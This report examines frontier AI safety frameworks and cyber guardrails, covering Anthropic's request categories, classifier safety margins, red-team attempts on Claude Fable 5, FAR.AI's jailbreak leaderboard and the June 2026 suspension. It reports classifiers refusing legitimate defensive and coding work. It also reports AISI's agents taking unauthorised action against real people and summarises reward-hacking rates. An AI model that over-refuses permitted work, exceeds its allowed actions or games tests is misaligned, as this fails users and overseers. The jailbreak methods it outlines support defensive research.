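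Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

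The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. It has none for cyber operations, which the Forum took from an older version. Claude Fable 5's cyber guardrails therefore seem to rest more on Anthropic's assessment of that model than on a threshold the company had set beforehand.

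Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. The new version adds lower "tracked" levels. A model that reaches one of these already gets a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update.

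### How much the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, published the most detailed independent scoring of the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares 12 companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. It gives each company a score on each criterion, along with the passages and reasoning behind the score.

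Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores are not very surprising, because nuclear power is a harsh standard for a young industry. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another.

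No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development and often left unclear who would make the final decision.

The scores measure written promises, and a company could keep a vague promise or break a precise one. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. Anthropic and Google have since rewritten their frameworks. The results are good evidence that outsiders could hold companies to few commitments in late 2025, but they don't show how well any model's guardrails work.

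The wording matters more now that some laws rely on it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for measurable risk levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluator, found that nine of 12 company policies included capability thresholds and nine included conditions for halting a release. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a rule about "significant" help, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

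### Fable 5's four categories

A threshold tells a developer that a model needs stronger guardrails, but a classifier needs to know what to do with a particular request. In July 2026 Anthropic published the list behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
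| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; turning a flaw into a working attack; testing industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow in many cases, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs after a break-in; teaching security | Allow |

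Anthropic prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders, even though some have legitimate purposes. Security teams, for example, regularly practise evading detection software to test their own defences. Anthropic blocks this anyway because the technique can do great harm and is common in real attacks.

In high-risk dual-use work, a professional and a criminal may send identical requests. A penetration test is legitimate when the system's owner has permitted it, but a classifier that reads a conversation can't verify that permission. Anthropic therefore planned to block such work for the public and allow it only for users it had vetted.

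Small differences in purpose can put requests at opposite ends of the list. Taking a malicious program apart to understand it is benign, but debugging the same code is prohibited. The list does not cover online fraud or cheating in games, though separate classifiers handle some of these problems.

Anthropic aims to block requests to find a flaw only when other widely available models could not easily find it. It argues that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly, and that refusing to find one that many other models would find protects nobody. It still blocks requests to write working exploits automatically. Anthropic uses a similar comparison, which it calls capability gain, to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

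This rule makes Anthropic's limits depend on its competitors. If another company releases a stronger model with weak guardrails, the same rule could let Fable 5 find more flaws, even though the world has become more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warned that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. But a fixed limit would deny defenders using Fable 5 help that attackers could get elsewhere. On balance, the relative rule seems better for flaws that have to be repaired anyway, but someone would have to keep checking what the other models can do.

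The rule is also hard to apply. A request to check a file for memory errors looks the same whether the error is obvious or one that only a top expert would notice. The classifiers check answers as well as requests, but they then have to estimate how hard a flaw was to find. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic blocks more than the rule requires.

### The safety margin

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The wider the margin, the more clearly safe a request must look before the classifier allows it. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

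An invented example shows how a wider margin blocks more harmless requests. Suppose users send a model 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones, and the developer can choose between two settings of its classifier. Setting A catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Setting B has a wider margin, so it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

| Invented figures | Setting A | Setting B |
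|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 8.7% | 1.9% |

Moving from setting A to setting B stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each harmful request stopped. That tradeoff would be bad if the worst result were a defaced website, but it could be worthwhile if a single request might help shut down a hospital. Harmful requests are so rare that even a quite accurate classifier mostly stops people who have done nothing wrong. Under setting A, which blocks fewer requests, more than nine in ten of those blocked are harmless.

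The example also doesn't account for attackers who try again. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average to get past setting A and 100 to get past setting B. The extra attempts give the developer more time to notice the account through monitoring and close it.

### The rates developers report

Developers seldom publish both of the rates in this example for the same set of requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, and it averages sessions from security engineers with those from people who never mention security. As the technology news site Tech Jack Solutions pointed out, users whose work triggers the classifier can learn little from the figure.

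The closest real match to the invented example is a test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. SecureBio gave OpenAI's models requests that it thought they should refuse and others that it considered benign. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. That increase in mistaken refusals is almost the same as between settings A and B, although Astra missed far more of the requests it was supposed to refuse. In OpenAI's own biology test, which covered the model without its outer classifiers, mistaken refusals rose less, from 1.1% to 2.2%. Testers chose the requests, so neither set of rates would hold for ordinary traffic.

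OpenAI has published how often Astra completes cybersecurity tasks useful for defence. Without special access, it completed 2.4% of requests for a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the basic level of OpenAI's vetted access, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The low default rates are mostly intentional. OpenAI knows that defenders need this work but has chosen to offer it only to those it has approved.

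Fable 5's safeguards also affected outsiders' measurements of the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. This drop on exam questions doesn't measure how often the safeguards interfere with ordinary work. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic later announced changes that would make its biology classifier block many fewer benign requests.

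### How OpenAI and Google draw the line

OpenAI's limits depend more openly on who is asking. For the general public, Astra's guardrails restrict large-scale automated searches for flaws and the building of attacks that combine several exploits. Approved defenders can do more, but some of the highest-risk requests are blocked for them too. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version, which refuses most dual-use requests that OpenAI normally allows.

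To enforce these limits, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology. A second, slower model then decides which kind of threat an answer involves and whether to block it. The second model can consider more context than a simple topic filter, so it need not treat a question about ransomware as a request to write it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both help the public with routine defence and keep exploit development mainly for vetted users, but they differ on finding flaws. OpenAI's published restriction depends on the scale and automation of the search, while Anthropic's depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. An automated search of thousands of projects for simple errors could therefore be allowed under Anthropic's rule but restricted under OpenAI's. Anthropic's list is also easier to check against a particular request, because OpenAI describes its limits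 mostly through access tiers and examples.

Google's rules on which requests to block are harder to compare because its framework sets safeguards for different levels of ability and doesn't sort requests into allowed and blocked ones. An outsider can learn from the framework and the Fairwind programme's rules who may use Google's strongest cyber model, but not which security questions the ordinary Gemini will refuse.

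### Complaints from defenders

Many security professionals say these limits stop them from doing their jobs. In August, Axios reported that defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's earlier security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the company's advanced test requests, and vetted researchers with access to it told OpenAI about persistent refusals. Ordinary programmers have also reported blocks on routine server and configuration questions, though nobody has counted how often this happens.

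The developers largely accept the complaint. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and in September it warned that they might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote that it expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Both companies promise to make their classifiers more precise, and both offer vetted access to professionals.

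Vetted access is reasonable for a security firm that knows it will need to write exploits. It helps less when a programmer's debugging session happens to look suspicious, since the programmer is unlikely to have thought of applying beforehand. The user usually still gets an answer, because blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards had diverted answers to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the user loses.

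### Who decides

Developers make nearly all of these decisions themselves, including the threshold, the categories and the size of the safety margin. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and top management decides whether they are sufficient. The US government is developing its own classified threshold, but only for deciding which models to review.

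Outside experts have had some influence on how developers measure models' abilities. OpenAI surveyed 14 of them before setting the pass mark for a new biology test, and invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop on the most serious biological threats. It used the experts' advice along with its own staff's judgement, but did not give the experts a vote. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of Fable 5's four categories to its Glasswing partners. It has invited comments on the categories and may change them in response.

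User complaints have led companies to change some safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less often after researchers objected to the earlier version. In June Anthropic kept a separate safeguard, which limits help with developing advanced AI models, but agreed to show users when it affected their work. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

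The US government and Amazon have had the clearest documented effect on what Fable 5 blocks. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could do the same, so the flaw-finding was low-risk by the standard Anthropic published in July. The company still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

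## Testing guardrails with red teams

Several red teams had attacked Claude Fable 5's guardrails before Amazon's researchers found a way past them. Red teams estimate how much time, skill and effort an attacker would need, and they help developers repair weaknesses before attackers find them, but they can't prove that guardrails are unbreakable.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic expected its cyber guardrails to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. It promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

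### What the testers receive

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what two government institutes, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), received when they tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them early versions of the classifiers before deploying them and let them see the classifiers' scores. It also provided the models in several forms, from one with no protection to one with every guardrail switched on, and documents explaining how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about and which specific requests it wanted to block.

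The unguarded version shows what the model can do without guardrails. Testers who don't have it can't tell whether a poor answer was weakened by a guardrail or the model didn't know the answer. The scores show whether a blocked attack came close to succeeding. The documents identify the requests that matter most, so testers don't waste days looking for them.

A criminal would have neither the scores nor the documents, so in this respect the tests are harsher than most real attacks. But testers usually have only a short time, while a criminal has no deadline, and the extra access partly makes up for this.

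Many outside testers get much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels for describing a tester's access. They wrote about tests of what a model can do, but the levels suit guardrail tests as well:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
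| AL1 | Sending requests and reading answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | A limited view of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

CAISI and AISI seem to have had different levels of access for different things. They had a great deal of information, but Anthropic doesn't mention them having any view of the models' internal workings. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. These levels are supposed to provide that definition.

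More access also brings risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester could leak what it learns about a classifier's weaknesses, misuse an unguarded model or carry one company's secrets to another. They think secure systems, contracts and limited accounts can control most of these risks, though setting them up takes staff time.

The model can also cause harm during a test. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI had given AI agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A tester that receives an unguarded model therefore needs strong containment of its own.

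### How long they have

Outside testers often get only days with a model. Charnock and colleagues found that the time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. They report that AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With more time, testers can design methods for the particular model, correct their mistakes and repeat their tests, but this can delay the developer's release.

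AISI's testing window for Fable 5 was too short to finish the work. Within a few hours of receiving the final version of the cyber guardrails, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks, in which the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, but they were still working on changes that might make this possible when Anthropic released it.

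AISI called these interim results from a "compressed testing window". It also warned against judging the guardrails' strength by how long the testing took, because it spent much of that time adapting its methods to longer tasks. The guardrails failed within hours on single questions, but not on the complete attacks that Anthropic worried about most, so whether they met Anthropic's bar of several days depends on what counts as breaking them.

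### What counts as a failure

Anthropic mainly measured whether a tester could make Fable 5 complete a harmful task. It wrote realistic tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw, building ransomware or taking over a target system, and chose ones that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed at one, the guardrails were therefore the likely reason. Anthropic treated universal jailbreaks, which worked on most or all of the tasks, as much more serious than jailbreaks that worked on only one.

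Even with such tasks, people can disagree about a result. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 before its release in September and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains why the company didn't accept them as failures. In one case the model had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, Anthropic decided that each of the model's answers was also permitted. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

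Anthropic's reading is reasonable if the weaker model could have done about as well alone. The company wrote that it expected this but didn't report testing it. Trajectory Labs' count is also reasonable, because an attacker cares about having a working exploit, not about which answers were permitted. Anthropic published enough detail for readers to see the disagreement, but it made the final decision about its own product.

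The developer can also change what counts as a failure between tests. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 often blocked. So when an automated attacker built by Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in 24 test scenarios, Anthropic didn't count that as a failure. The attacker produced no working exploits.

Developers make similar judgements about claims from the public. After a researcher said he had jailbroken Fable 5 days after its launch, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere, SecurityWeek reported.

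No common standard exists to settle such disputes. A GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare across models.

### From a failure to a fix

After a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer has to reproduce it before changing the guardrail and running the attack again. OpenAI described this process for GPT-5.6 and continued it during the model's preview period.

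A narrow fix may stop one jailbreak but leave similar ones working. When the government testers found a universal jailbreak in an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, the company redesigned the system to address the underlying weakness. Several rounds of testing helped with this. During critical periods, Anthropic and the institutes were in contact every day, so the testers could attack each new version while they still remembered how the last one had failed.

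Changes to Fable 5's guardrails made an attack by Trajectory Labs harder but didn't prevent it. Trajectory Labs had found a way to make a model with an earlier version of the guardrails exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. After Anthropic changed the guardrails, Trajectory Labs needed five days to get its approach working again.

Ideally, the tester who found a problem also checks the final fix, but this doesn't always happen. In April 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment.

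Automated tests are easier to repeat. Anthropic uses an unguarded Claude model as an attacker and gives it up to 400 exchanges with the guarded model on each task. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed some of the tasks and improved the grading, so it also ran the new test on three older models, eight times each. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. If Anthropic had compared the new score with the one it published in June, it could have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the guardrails.

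### How the testers compare

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested the model's guardrails with its own automated attacker, a government institute and several companies. The contracted companies mostly attacked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar guardrails, not Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 exchanges per task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual guardrails |
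| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions and parts of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | About five days on each of two approaches | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
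| An unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

AISI and the unnamed partner both tested the final guardrails with single questions. AISI developed a new jailbreak and had it working within hours. The partner tried jailbreaks that were already public, which a careful developer will have blocked. None of them worked, so Anthropic could have published a perfect score if it had hired only the partner.

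In-house teams can test earlier, more often and on a larger scale than anyone else. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, though the number of hours doesn't show how strong the guardrails are. In-house testers also share their employer's assumptions about what an attacker would try, and their employer wants to release the model.

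AISI has an especially strong record among the government institutes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI says that his team has broken every model it has tested. He also says that guardrails have improved mainly because developers invested in them, and that he has not yet seen evidence that models become much harder to jailbreak just by getting smarter.

Even so, the institutes depend on voluntary access, and their results are not equally visible. Anthropic quoted AISI at length on Fable 5's cyber guardrails but didn't mention CAISI in that part of its report, though CAISI may still have done some testing. AISI publishes some of its own work, but only one of the seven posts its red team listed from February to November 2026 is about jailbreaks. The others cover subjects like cheating by models and the reliability of the monitors that watch them.

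Contracted firms bring specialist skills, and a developer can hire several with different methods, but their assignments are often small. 10a Labs spent 20 hours on Fable 5, while participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty put in an estimated 1,000 hours. The developer also usually supplies the tasks, so it influences what the firm looks for.

The developer also pays the firm that tests its model. A firm that depends on a few developers for its business has a reason not to become known as difficult. Nobody has shown that any of these firms softened a finding, and Trajectory Labs reported results that its client disputed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest. Payment from a common fund would weaken the incentive to please developers, though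 they would still control access to their models.

Partner companies see how guardrails behave in ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 of them gave feedback on real uses of the model before its release. Most customers are better placed to notice unnecessary refusals than to find jailbreaks. Some partners have large security teams that can do both, as Amazon's finding on Fable 5 showed.

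### Developers testing each other

Rival developers have the skills to red-team each other's models and don't depend on each other for money. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards, so the tests mostly examined the behavior the models had learned in training. OpenAI found Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 easier to jailbreak than its own o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its Claude models to help with simulated misuse.

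In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. Each would access the other's commercial models through the interface that business customers use, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Neither would keep the data it obtained. Rai (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the companies had not presented the agreement as complete and that the details could change. No signing seems to have been announced since then.

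Under the reported terms, the agreement would cover models already on sale, so it would not help a developer find problems before release. The ban on keeping data would reassure companies that worry about a rival learning from their models' answers, but it could make a disputed result harder to check later. Rivals also have mixed motives, since each benefits when the other looks unsafe but knows that its own models will be tested next.

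### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models

Tests that developers arrange rarely show which company has the strongest guardrails, because each developer chooses its own tasks and testers. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, attacked models from four companies in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard*, its technical report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), covers five areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

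The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each area. Outside specialists reviewed the more technical half to make sure the requests were realistic and had little legitimate use. The team then collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and built a tool to combine them. The tool produced 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated weak ones in stages. It first tested each attack on eight requests in an area. If the attack worked on at least half of them, the team tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak. Three automated graders decided whether an answer was helpful, relevant and specific enough to count as a success.

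These were the results for the newest model from each company:

| | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

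Of the 500 expert-guided attacks, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. A skilled attacker would probably need only one or two tries. The dollar figures assume a random search with FAR.AI's own tool, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

A newer model wasn't always safer. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number of them in each of the other four areas.

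FAR.AI attributes the gap between companies to layers of independent guardrails, which Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving for more than a year. It argues in its press release, *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026), that an attacker would have had to defeat all the layers at once. The comparison can't prove this explanation, because the four models differ in many other ways, but the explanation fits what Davies found about investment. Strict guardrails at Anthropic do little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from Grok.

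FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards to improve the safeguards of the weakest models. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of these common techniques can reliably get dangerous help from it in the five areas. Each necessary defence is already in use at some developer, so a company can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Developers could learn to pass any fixed test without making their models much safer, so the standard will be useful only if FAR.AI keeps revising the attacks, as it plans to.

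### Why finding no jailbreaks is not proof

FAR.AI could have missed universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol even among the attacks its tool can produce. The tool can make more than 100 million combinations. If one in 330 of them worked, there would be roughly 300,000 working jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The 500 expert-guided attacks make so high a number less likely, because they succeeded far more often than random ones on the weaker models.

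FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. If the graders missed successes at that rate everywhere, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the zeros are less certain.

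More importantly, FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which are often the most effective against well-defended models, because they cost much more to run. In June the Italian research institute AI4I had used such attacks in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 models* (2026). The strongest got harmful answers from Fable 5 on at most 6.1% of 7,826 requests, and from Opus 4.8 on 11.5%. The requests covered ten kinds of harm, many of them outside FAR.AI's five areas. A technique that works on 6% of requests is far from universal, though 6.1% still amounts to about 480 requests in this study.

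FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, an older model, although AISI had found one in six hours that April. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime, which may explain the difference, but AISI's more advanced methods might also have worked again. Either way, a zero on the leaderboard doesn't show that a government-level attacker would fail.

A new attack method can also quickly weaken an earlier test result. By January 2026 Anthropic's testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In February AISI announced an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs later tried that method for about five days on Anthropic's guardrails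 for Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single questions.

Other results from June support FAR.AI's conclusion that Anthropic's guardrails had become much stronger. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The remaining 11 show that the guardrails weren't complete, though a count of jailbreaks doesn't show how much harm each could do, and 0DIN's business depends on demand for such findings. In September Anthropic wrote that it had still found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, its highest level, for Fable 5.

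FAR.AI didn't measure how useful the harmful answers would be to an attacker, and it tested the models only in conversation. A model that can use software tools for hours gives an attacker more opportunities and the guardrails more to monitor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model behaves in other settings. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a research paper from November in which Anthropic similarly argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

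The choice of attacks can distort a test in the same way. In November AISI published a case study showing that this choice can make an evaluation of AI monitors misleading. A developer could pick weak attacks deliberately, to get a good result, or by accident.

### Keeping up with new models

A red-team result applies to one version of the guardrails, and developers change them often. Anthropic added a cyber classifier to Fable 5 after the June tests, so FAR.AI's attacks in mid-July faced different defences from those AISI had broken through. By December all four companies had released newer models. The July ranking is therefore good evidence of which companies had invested in guardrails by that summer, but weaker evidence of what their current models will refuse.

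Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker covers some of the newer ones. It started with 17 benchmarks, including 12 that Gray Swan developed with NVIDIA. Among other things, they measure dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, cybersecurity risks, and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. Anyone may reuse the results if they credit Gray Swan.

The scores in the launch announcement measure reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. These scores can't be used to update FAR.AI's ranking because they are little guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks. A model can do its assigned work honestly and still help a criminal who asks in the right way.

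Gray Swan runs the bug bounty for Anthropic's cyber safeguards and tested Fable 5.1 before its release, so it knows some of these guardrails unusually well. That experience should help it design hard tests. It also publishes the underlying results, so other researchers can check whether it is more lenient with its customers' models than with others.

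## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a partner's finding led to a frontier model being taken off the market for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. By Thursday, Amazon researchers had bypassed its guardrails and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. On Friday, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for partners. Anthropic switched off both models for all users that evening.

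| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells senior US officials about the finding |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
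| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| June 14–16 | Anthropic's technical staff hold talks in Washington without reaching a deal |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Why everyone lost access

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner within the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not ban the models outright, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone. The Glasswing partners therefore lost access to Mythos 5 too.

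The Commerce Department had never used export controls in this way. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that under three of the department's own advisory opinions, remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

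Politicians in allied countries saw the shutdown as a warning about depending on American companies. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

### How serious the finding was

Anthropic disputed from the start that the finding justified a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, described the flaws as few, minor and already known. Anthropic had found that other public models could discover them without any bypass.

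By June 30, Anthropic had found in further tests that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The June 12 statement had made the finding sound somewhat milder than it was by omitting this demonstration.

These comparisons are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the technique itself offered nothing new, because it might also have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities and only let through routine defensive work that the classifiers block as part of their safety margin. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own product, and its account includes no trials of the technique on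 harder targets.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that AI models need to help defenders in exactly this way (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

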